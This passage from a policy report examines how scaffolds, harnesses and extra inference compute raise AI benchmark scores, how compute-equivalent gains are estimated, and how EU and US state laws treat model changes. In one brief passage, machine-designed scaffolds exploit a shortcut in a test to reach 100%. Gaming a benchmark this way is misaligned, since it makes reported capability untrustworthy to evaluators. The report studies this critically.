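*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a different approach, developed by Johan Land, an independent researcher. His system presents each puzzle to commercial models as text, as a picture and as a programming task, and collects up to 29 candidate answers. GPT-5.2 produces 21 of them, Gemini 3 seven and Claude Opus 4.5 one. The system then calls GPT-5.2 three more times to judge the candidates. In each call, the model reads all the candidates with their reasoning and picks the two answers it rates most likely to be correct. If the first eight candidates largely agree, the system skips the remaining ones to save money. Land used the models through their makers' paid interfaces and trained none of them.

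The table gives verified scores on puzzles that the organisers keep unpublished. The score for Gemini 3 Pro on its own comes from ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the test, and most of the others come from the leaderboard that Land reproduces. The exact cost of Poetiq's run also appears in TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

| Configuration | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
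|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| Poetiq's system on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, highest effort setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high effort setting | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land's system on three models | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Poetiq's system added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score at about 38 times the cost. Land's system scored 20 points more than GPT-5.2 alone at about 20 times the cost. A large part of both gains may be inference gain. But Google's heavy-reasoning product, Deep Think, cost more than twice as much per puzzle as Poetiq's system and solved fewer puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro cost about eight times as much as GPT-5.2 alone and scored only 1.3 points more. The results evidently depended on how a system used the extra computing as well as on how much it used. But prices are only a rough guide to computing,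 and Land thinks that failed calls to OpenAI's servers inflated his bill.

Land compares his result with "Gemini 3 Pro" at 54.0%, as if that were the model's score on its own. The leaderboard in the same paper lists that score under Poetiq's system, which scored 23 points higher than the model alone.

Part of the gain from Land's system came from how its judges chose among candidate answers. His records cover the 167 test grids in the published puzzles, where the system scored 76.1%. At least one candidate was right for 144 of the grids, and the system gave a correct final answer for 128. A majority vote on the same candidates would have solved eight fewer. For one grid, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, but the judges still included the only correct candidate among their choices. For another, no candidate was right, but a judge combined parts of several into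 a correct answer. Judging accounted for only 13% of the spending.

Each of Land's headline scores comes from a single run, because a full run cost about $2,400. He adjusted the system on the published puzzles, though it did nearly as well on the unpublished ones. He never ran it with one of the three models removed, so it isn't clear how much of the gain GPT-5.2 could have achieved alone. Neither Land's system nor Poetiq's run on Gemini 3 Pro changed any weights, but they differ under a change rule because a developer with approval for GPT-5.2 alone would be adding two other models if it adopted Land's design.

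### A system for research mathematics

The AI co-mathematician works on much longer tasks. A coordinating agent discusses the problem with the user, settles the goals and assigns them to separate workstreams. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can call agents that search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. The scaffold also enforces some rules in software. For example, a coding agent cannot mark its program as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer accepts them. Zheng and colleagues say the system runs on standard Gemini models with no custom training.

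The developers tested the system on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote as short projects. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, entered the problems itself so that the developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of 48 (48%), a record in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mainly relies on, had scored 19%. The system solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, and failed on two that other systems had solved.

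The two scores come from different conditions. Epoch's usual scaffold lets a model run Python code but sets a hard limit on tokens. The AI co-mathematician had no limit on tokens or model calls and could work on a problem for up to 48 hours. It could also pass proofs to Gemini Deep Think, which reasons for longer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gain to parallel work, enforced reviews and tools, and acknowledge that the system probably cost more to run than the earlier ones tested. They liken the number of model calls per problem to that of a long session with a coding assistant. The 29-point difference therefore fairly measures what a user gains by switching configurations, but not what the scaffold would add with equal computing.

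Epoch's test allowed no human help, although the system is designed to work with people. When the mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question in group theory, one of its reviewer agents found a gap in the proof it had produced. Lackenby saw how to fill the gap, and the system then wrote up a complete proof.

### Why the best scaffold varies

A scaffold helps most when it supplies something the model lacks for a particular task. In Land's tests, one puzzle depended on enlarging a small region of the grid. Seven of the ten candidates produced from a picture of the puzzle were correct, compared with one of the eight produced from text and none of the 11 produced by writing code. Another puzzle required tracing the edges of shapes, and only the candidates produced by writing code were correct. ARC Prize says the loops it has seen so far are specific to one kind of task, and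 that a general method needs some way to check answers. It also says the underlying model must already know the subject.

Scaffolds also have to fit the model. Land dropped Claude Opus 4.5 from the picture and programming tasks because it solved little that the other models missed. He kept it for text, where it was sometimes the only model to succeed. Three GPT-5.2 judges did better than a mixed panel of models. When Poetiq moved its system to GPT-5.2, it adjusted the prompt and the code. The new version solved 75% of the published puzzles for under $8 each, according to The Decoder.

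A prompting technique that helps one generation of models can make the next perform worse. Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that telling a model to think step by step improved its results on many tests. Land found that detailed instructions of this kind made current models worse on the hardest puzzles. Prescribed stages, hints and strict output formats all lowered the score, so his final prompt gives the examples and asks for little more than an answer with an explanation. He thinks the models spent effort on following the template, and that all the candidate answers then tended to contain the same mistake. Newer models also learn to reason at length in training, so they need the instruction less. Land's results come from development work, not controlled tests.

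The best scaffold varies by model and task. Goemans and colleagues conclude that developers may not find the best one before release, so outsiders could find a better one.

### Why a published scaffold spreads cheaply

Building a good scaffold takes skill and many trial runs, but much less money than training a leading model. Poetiq had six people, took six months and spent $40,000 on hardware, according to Puck. Land worked alone for a few months, using AI tools to help write and design the software.

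Copying a scaffold costs even less, because it consists of ordinary code and written instructions. Poetiq and Land both published theirs, and Land included more than seven million lines of records from his test run. Anyone with an account at the model providers can download the code and try it the same day. By contrast, a company can keep a model's weights on its own servers, and competitors would need a large training run to produce something similar. Goemans and colleagues also point out that scaffold recipes spread freely once people know them.

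The user still has to pay for the computing each time, and $39 per puzzle is too much for many everyday uses. A copied scaffold may also need adjustment for another task, or work less well when a provider changes the model behind it. But Tom's Guide reports that Poetiq's system can adapt to a new model within hours. An existing public scaffold could therefore get more out of a new model on the day of its release than the provider's own tests did.

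## How large are the gains, and how are they measured?

A scaffold that adds 23 points on abstract puzzles is hard to compare with a tool that adds 15 points in mathematics, because a point is harder to gain on some tests than on others. To make gains comparable, researchers can convert each one into the amount of extra training that would have produced it, or they can keep the model and the test fixed and change only the configuration.

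### Compute-equivalent gain

Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the effect of an enhancement. Davidson and colleagues proposed the measure in December 2023 and calculated it in four steps.

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its score on a test.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
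4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step requires a curve that relates scores to training compute. A common simplification is that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, b:

score = a + b × log10(C).

An enhancement that adds d points then matches the extra training when b × log10(C′/C) = d, so

compute-equivalent gain = C′/C = 10^(d/b).

Suppose training a model with ten times as much compute adds 10 points to its test score, and giving it a search tool adds 15. The tool's gain is then 10^1.5, or about 32, meaning the developer would need about 32 times as much training compute to get the same score without the tool.

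The answer is very sensitive to b. The same tool's gain would be 1,000 if tenfold compute added only 5 points, and 10 if it added 15 points. A high figure can therefore mean that the tool helps a lot, or that more training helps little on that test.

Davidson and colleagues applied this formula to LATS, an agent that searches through many possible solutions. On a question-answering test, LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler agent. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, with roughly ten times the training compute by outside estimates. The formula therefore gives a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call this estimate very uncertain because the slope is based on only two models.

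### The 2023 estimates

Davidson and colleagues used results from other papers and ran no experiments of their own. Most of those papers had too little data for a curve, and in these cases the team looked for a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger model without it. Toolformer, for example, beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain was more than 20.

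Davidson and colleagues sorted the enhancements into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Most had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. In a summary of the paper, they say that some enhancements improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. The table lists a selection.

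| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of training compute | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one test, about 2 on others | none | roughly 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | up to 10 times |
| LATS on a programming test | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Toolformer | over 20 on some tests, none in translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
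| GPT-3 with a web browser | over 13 | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| A trained checker that picks from 100 solutions | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

Only the first three rows leave all weights fixed. Every tool and data method in the survey involved fine-tuning, as did most methods for choosing among solutions. The range of 5 to 20 is therefore not an estimate for configuration changes alone, although developers can now add many of the same tools without further training.

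The systems in the fixed-weight rows also used much more compute per answer. By Ord's rough exchange rate, 80 times as much inference compute is worth about 21 times as much training compute, so a gain of "over 10" for LATS doesn't show that its search method added anything beyond the extra compute. The rate also fits another result in the survey. A small version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming model, beat a version trained with about 100 times the compute when it could generate a million candidate programs instead of a thousand. By Ord's rate, that thousandfold increase is worth about 126 times as much training compute.

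Davidson and colleagues call some of the larger estimates implausibly high and suspect that the straight-line curve doesn't fit. For fine-tuning on scientific text, the formula gives a gain of 1,700 on one mathematics test, and adding a majority vote raises it to 1.2 million. Goemans and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as evidence that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute, a claim that appears to rest on estimates of this kind.

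All these estimates come from models that predate reasoning training. Even at the time, Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in data from newer models. They had also overestimated the original gain because the largest model in the comparison had received too little training for its size.

The measure does not work for agents. No amount of training would let a language model browse the web without a browser, so there is no C′ to estimate. Davidson and colleagues recommended comparing agent designs with each other, and most of the recent evidence comes from such comparisons.

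### One model in two harnesses

The largest recent difference comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions an AI system needs with a human baseline.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both results on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The table shows four of the six effort settings, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

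| Effort setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harnesses differ in what information they preserve for the model. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue from its earlier work.

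OpenAI had described the effect two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn, and eventually could no longer see its early moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra point the same way.

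More computing can't explain these gains, though it might explain those from many of the scaffolds in the previous section. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort setting, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. The adapter also made the effort setting almost irrelevant. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

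ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes the models easier to compare. But OpenAI uses both memory settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so a safety test in a minimal harness would have measured a much weaker configuration than the one customers use.

People can easily credit the model with a gain that comes from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in a different harness, called Standard. Switching to the new model within the Standard harness raised the score by 55 points, to 62.7%, and changing the harness added the other 37. This split depends on the order of the steps, because GPT-5.6 Sol would also have scored higher with the second harness's better memory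 settings.

### Other comparisons on a fixed model

The effect is usually smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points for models that appear with at least two scaffolds. The median gap between models was 12.0 points for scaffolds that appear with several models. Repeat entries of the same scaffold and model differed by a median of 5.4 points, so random variation and small revisions are unlikely to explain the whole gap between scaffolds.

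One scaffold fixed 198 of the 500 bugs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 277 and 314 in later entries under the same name. A developer can apparently improve a scaffold a great deal without announcing a new product. But leaderboard data can't isolate the cause, because teams choose their own models and put different amounts of effort into tuning.

A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on 139 general-assistant questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each model made up to three attempts per question with each of three scaffolds:

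- ReAct, a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool.
- A scaffold with separate roles for planning, acting and rating the progress.
- A scaffold in which the model writes a full plan before it can use any tools.

The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles. These figures exclude runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the largest gap for Opus falls from 28 points to 14. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points on the same questions. Extra output doesn't explain the pattern, since ReAct produced about 65% more output tokens than the plan-first scaffold, averaged over the models.

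Tools may account for part of the gain. Starace left ReAct with its original tools, which included a browser but no text editor, while the other two scaffolds shared a different set. With Opus, those two had nearly the same estimated advantage over ReAct, so the 28 points may come more from the tools than from the division into roles. The cause matters little for a rule about configurations, but a developer who copied only the roles might see a smaller gain.

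Some scaffold changes produce no significant gain. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, found no significant difference between its own general scaffolds and the commercial ones that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their models. It compared them on time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat the plain ReAct loop with Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's more elaborate scaffold with GPT-5 in only 14.5%.

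To test whether Claude Code needed more tokens, METR raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the result barely changed. METR suggests that the commercial products did no better because people mostly use them interactively and correct them along the way, whereas the agents in the test worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond.

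These results are compatible because METR compared scaffolds that already gave the models workable tools and memory, whereas the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did not give the model something it relied on. Changing a configuration can add a lot if the original was poor, but may add nothing if it already worked well.

### Sources of error

The most common problem is that the systems being compared use unequal amounts of computing. The AI co-mathematician's 29-point advantage, for example, came with no limit on tokens. Less visible resources, such as memory, also affect scores. Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and changed only the resources of the machine the agent worked on. Success rates rose as the limits loosened, partly because a brief spike in memory use can shut down an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

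Scores can also depend on the interface used to access the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that the company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a customer-service test. By contrast, changing the prompt and randomness settings moved an open model's score on 198 science questions only between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance could have produced with that number of questions.

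Small samples exaggerate differences. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that switching the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on tau-bench by 26.7 points. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted only 15 tasks, once each, so the difference amounts to four tasks.

A builder can also tune a scaffold to the test. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models designed scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model that averaged 48.8% on four tests without one. The scaffolds added 27.5 points on average, and with the best of them the small model outscored the larger GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four tests. The designers never saw the final test questions, so the scaffolds worked on new questions of the same kind. But the questions on one test contained a shortcut that a scaffold could exploit every time, and the score on that test reached 100%. A gain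 like that is unlikely to carry over to other work.

The combined gain from several techniques can't be calculated by just adding or multiplying their separate gains. If a calculator and a majority vote each have a compute-equivalent gain of 10, their combined gain may be well below 100, because both correct many of the same arithmetic slips. AlphaCode's developers added six techniques, most of them changes to fine-tuning, one after another to one version of the model. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the steps lowered it slightly. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns from combining enhancements but found too little data to estimate them.

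Most of these tests also measure ordinary work rather than the dangerous capabilities that thresholds cover. Eli and Joel tried to extend the compute-equivalent estimates for SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, and concluded that researchers need to test enhancements directly on dangerous capabilities. AISI's hacking exercises do this for cyber attacks. Coding test results are a poorer guide to biology or chemistry, where answers are harder to check.

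### Do stronger models absorb the gains?

Reasoning training has already made some prompting tricks unnecessary, and the same may happen to scaffolds. If models learn to plan, check their work and recover from errors, software that does these things for them will add less. On this view, a developer that tests a strong model in a sensible scaffold has measured nearly everything the model can do, and later changes to the scaffold need little scrutiny.

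Coding results give this view some support. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects SWE-bench scores from different scaffolds. They ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o and from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together. With Opus 4.5, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code scored within a point of a much more elaborate one. Epoch AI also found that scaffolds matter more for weaker models, with scores on the same test differing by up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 11% for GPT-5.

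The gap narrows partly because a model that already solves three quarters of the problems has less room to improve. The best scaffold removes 20% of the worst scaffold's failures for GPT-4o, 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16% for the two Opus models. The benefit still declines by this measure, but much less than it does in points, where it drops from 20 to about 4.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that success depends more on the base model than on the scaffold. The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown chemicals, across eight scientific fields. In their statistical model, differences in the base models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%.

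These percentages depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers compared. They used three models of very different strength and two simple scaffolds that work similarly. More varied scaffolds could easily have accounted for a larger share. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, where scaffolds vary much more, a similar analysis in *Coding Agents Have Converged* estimated that scaffold effects spanned 37.6 points and model effects 47.9.

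In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to improve results on routine machine-learning work, but on chemical identification the agents improved only when they received almost the entire solution. For problems of this kind, better outside guidance did not make up for the model's weak reasoning.

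Goemans and colleagues accept that basic additions yield smaller gains as models improve, but argue that complex systems, with many rounds of work and extensive tools, can yield larger ones. They point to a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate hacking scaffold around Claude Code in 2025. That case shows that a capable model makes such a system worth building, but not how the gain changes from one model to the next.

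Starace predicted, before collecting the data, that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but his results were mixed. On the easier questions, the prediction held for Anthropic's three models once he excluded the faulty runs. The gap shrank from 25 points for the smallest model to 13 and then 3 for the largest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model gained as much as the weakest. The difference in tools also affects these figures. GPT-5.5, another leading model, gained little.

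Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 also shows that a very strong model can still gain a great deal. But the Provider Adapter is simple memory management of the kind OpenAI trains its models to use, so the jump isn't evidence for complex scaffolds. The result in *AI4AI at Test-Time* is also inconclusive, because the larger model that the small one overtook had no scaffold and might have regained the lead with one.

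The data support a limited version of the absorption argument. Strong models need less help with planning and routine coding, and swapping one competent scaffold for another often makes little difference. They still gain when a configuration supplies something they can't produce themselves, such as a record of their earlier reasoning or a tool they lacked. There is little evidence that complex scaffolds bring increasing returns, or that gains disappear on hard tasks. A developer therefore can't assume that a scaffold that added 5 points to its last model will add no more than that to the next.

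Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety margin, so that safeguards apply before a model reaches the level its developer considers dangerous. The measurements don't yet support a single figure for the margin's size. A 5-point margin would have covered the change from ReAct to Claude Code in METR's test, but less than a fifth of the 28-point change in Starace's.

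## Which laws define a change by training or weights?

A large enough upgrade will use up any safety margin a developer keeps, and the system will then need a new assessment. A law can require that assessment only if it covers the model and treats the upgrade as a relevant change. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) use training compute to decide which models their laws cover, but they differ on what counts as a change.

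### The European Union's compute line

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which comes from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic operations. A model with 100 billion weights reaches this threshold at about 17 trillion training tokens. The provider of a model with systemic risk, meaning the company that puts it on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

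These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what goes into the total. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They cite recital 111 of the Act, under which the total includes computing meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If a developer has a model write 100 solutions and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100, unless the data are public. None of the computing counts if the same model writes 100 solutions for a customer and the software returns the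 best one.

A model's configuration can still affect its classification. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it lacks the presumed capabilities, and the guidelines strongly advise the provider to describe the expected tool use and context length. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again. A provider that won an exemption for a model with few tools would arguably have to give this notice before adding many. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

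### When the EU treats a changed model as new

Under the guidelines, a model begins with its large pre-training run, and all later development by its provider is part of the same model. They mention quantisation, a form of compression that stores each weight at lower precision, as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. By this definition, a chatbot and the reasoning model its provider later trains from it are one model, however much the training improves performance. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's note, confirms that later development by the original provider never creates a new model.

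The provider must still assess and reduce systemic risk throughout the model's life, including while people are using it. The guidelines suggest more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. In principle, this covers adding a browser tool as well as retraining. But the guidelines don't list which updates count as key decisions. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice covers this in more detail.

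A separate test applies to a company that modifies another firm's model. The company becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it can't determine or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The one-third threshold is an indicator of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the broader principle. The Commission thinks few modifications currently reach the threshold but expects the number to grow.

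### "Substantially modified" in three US states

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. That total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". The governor signed the law in September 2025, and National Law Review listed its duties as in effect in August 2026.

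A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The developer does not need state approval before release.

The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework that includes its criteria for deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the definition it chooses has legal force. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also publish reports, but it does not have to write a framework or adopt a definition.

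Some of California's wording suggests that a new tool could be a substantial modification. The law defines an AI model broadly, as a "machine-based system" that works out from its input how to generate outputs. It also defines "model weight", but uses the term in its rules on theft and security, not in the clause on modified versions. Other wording suggests that a new tool would not count. The law lists "other material modifications" next to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both kinds of training. It also defines deployment to include making a model available for "combination with other software", which implies that the other software is not part of the model. A large developer could therefore defend either reading in its framework.

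New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert. The original bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the same wording as California's on substantially modified versions. As in California, frameworks must explain when a modification requires disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law gives a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, which it could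 use to define "substantially modified".

The Illinois General Assembly passed a similar law, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that this law doesn't define a substantial modification either. Developers don't have to publish a framework until January 2028, but the clause on transparency reports has no separate start date. Illinois therefore appears to require reports on substantially modified models for a year before it requires developers to explain the term, although large developers must already explain it in California.

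A different Illinois bill, introduced in February 2026, based its test on the results of a change. It waived the safety protocol and transparency report if the developer foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and a frontier model it had already evaluated. A harmless fine-tune would easily qualify for the waiver. But the duties arose when a developer released a frontier model, so it isn't clear that adding a browser to a released model would have triggered them.

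### Six changes under each test

The table applies these tests to six changes. The second column shows whether the change would bring a model just below a compute threshold under the law. The last two columns concern a model that is already covered. Paragraph numbers refer to the Commission's guidelines and section numbers to California's law. The corresponding clauses in Illinois's law are in sections 5 and 10(c), and New York's law uses the same definition and wording.

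| Change | Crosses the compute line? | New model or provider in the EU? | New report in the three states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tune | Triggered if the total passes the line (para. 119; § 22757.11(i)(2)) | Not triggered: same model (para. 23), or under one third if an outsider does it (para. 63) | Unclear: "substantially modified" is undefined (§ 22757.12(c)) |
| Compression to lower precision | Not triggered: little or no training (para. 119; § 22757.11(i)) | Not triggered: same model (para. 23), or under one third (para. 63) | Unclear (§ 22757.12(c)) |
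| Higher effort setting | Not triggered: the computing comes after deployment (para. 119; § 22757.11(i)) | Not triggered: same model during use (para. 23) | Unclear (§ 22757.12(c)) |
| New browser tool | Not triggered: no training (para. 119; § 22757.11(i)) | Not triggered: same model during use (para. 23) | Unclear (§ 22757.12(c)) |
| Third party's scaffold | Not triggered: no training (para. 119; § 22757.11(i)) | Not triggered: no training compute (para. 63) | Not triggered: the builder is not a frontier developer (§ 22757.11(h)) |
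| Retrieval over restricted data | Not triggered: no training on the data (para. 119; § 22757.11(i)) | Not triggered: same model (para. 23), or no training compute (para. 63) | Unclear if the developer adds it (§ 22757.12(c)); not triggered if a customer does (§ 22757.11(h)) |

The EU entries for the effort setting depend on recital 111, which is limited to the period before deployment. That limit makes it unlikely that providers must count inference compute, although the guidelines' instruction to count all computing that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities" could include it if read alone.

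The scaffold row assumes that the builder has never trained a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies are not frontier developers under the New York law if they only build on other firms' models, including through a paid interface. In the EU, such a builder may have duties as the provider of an AI system, and the Act has a separate rule on substantial changes to high-risk systems. If the model's own developer adopted the scaffold, the state-law entry would change to "unclear".

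### Harmless changes that count and large gains that don't

Suppose a company trains a model with 9.99 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^23 more to give it a politer tone. The total is now 1.001 × 10^26, so the model falls under all three state laws even though it is no more dangerous. The same could happen at the EU's threshold, although the guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure, and this fine-tuning adds only 0.2%.

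The one-third rule could have more serious consequences. A company might train a model with systemic risk on legal texts in Baltic languages, using more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines would presume that the new version also has high-impact capabilities, even if the training had taught it only law and grammar. The company would take on the full set of systemic-risk duties unless it persuaded the Commission otherwise.

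The tests also miss large gains, such as the 36 points that GPT-6 Astra gained on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness. A developer could release a model with a limit of 1 million tokens and later raise it to 50 million. That could let the model solve the hacking tasks that AISI's agents solved only with very large token budgets. The change would not add to the model's training compute, so a model below the compute threshold would stay below it.

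Even a change to the weights can bring a large gain while staying far below the EU's computing limit for outside modifiers. Toolformer's fine-tuning, for example, used about a three-hundredth of the computing that the one-third rule allows.

### The case against training-compute thresholds

Ord argues that scaling up inference at deployment threatens regulation based on training compute. A compute threshold is supposed to single out the few models that could be dangerous. If users can raise a model's capability after training, a model below the threshold may perform like one above it.

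By Ord's rough exchange rate between inference and pre-training, a model trained with half the EU threshold of 10^25 operations would need less than three times its usual inference compute to perform like a model at the threshold. A model trained with 10^24 operations would need about 27 times its usual inference compute. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations gets 10,000 times its usual inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. The exchange rate gives a slightly lower figure, about 6 × 10^26, still above both the EU and the state thresholds.

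Ord expects the problem to appear first in a few important tasks, where a user might use 100,000 times as much computing, and then to spread as companies build more data centres and make their software more efficient. He thinks OpenAI's deep research tool, released in early 2025, may already have outperformed a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations while technically staying below that threshold.

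Ord says that adding inference compute to the threshold would be difficult because the present rules regulate dangerous objects, while a rule that counted inference would have to regulate dangerous uses. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. As a possible fix, he suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps at 10^24, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. But he warns that this would make the rules more complex and leave fewer clear boundaries.

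If larger models get the same increase in inference compute, they will probably remain more capable than small ones. The European Commission's guidelines define high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, not by a fixed level, so a small model that improves at the same pace may never count as having them. But a small model that becomes able to break into a hospital's network is dangerous even if a larger one can do it faster.

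*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to regulate inference, summarises Hooker's argument that compute thresholds are shortsighted because they ignore improvements at run time and assume a stable relationship between training compute and risk. According to Hooker, a model trained with more compute can pose less risk than one trained with less.

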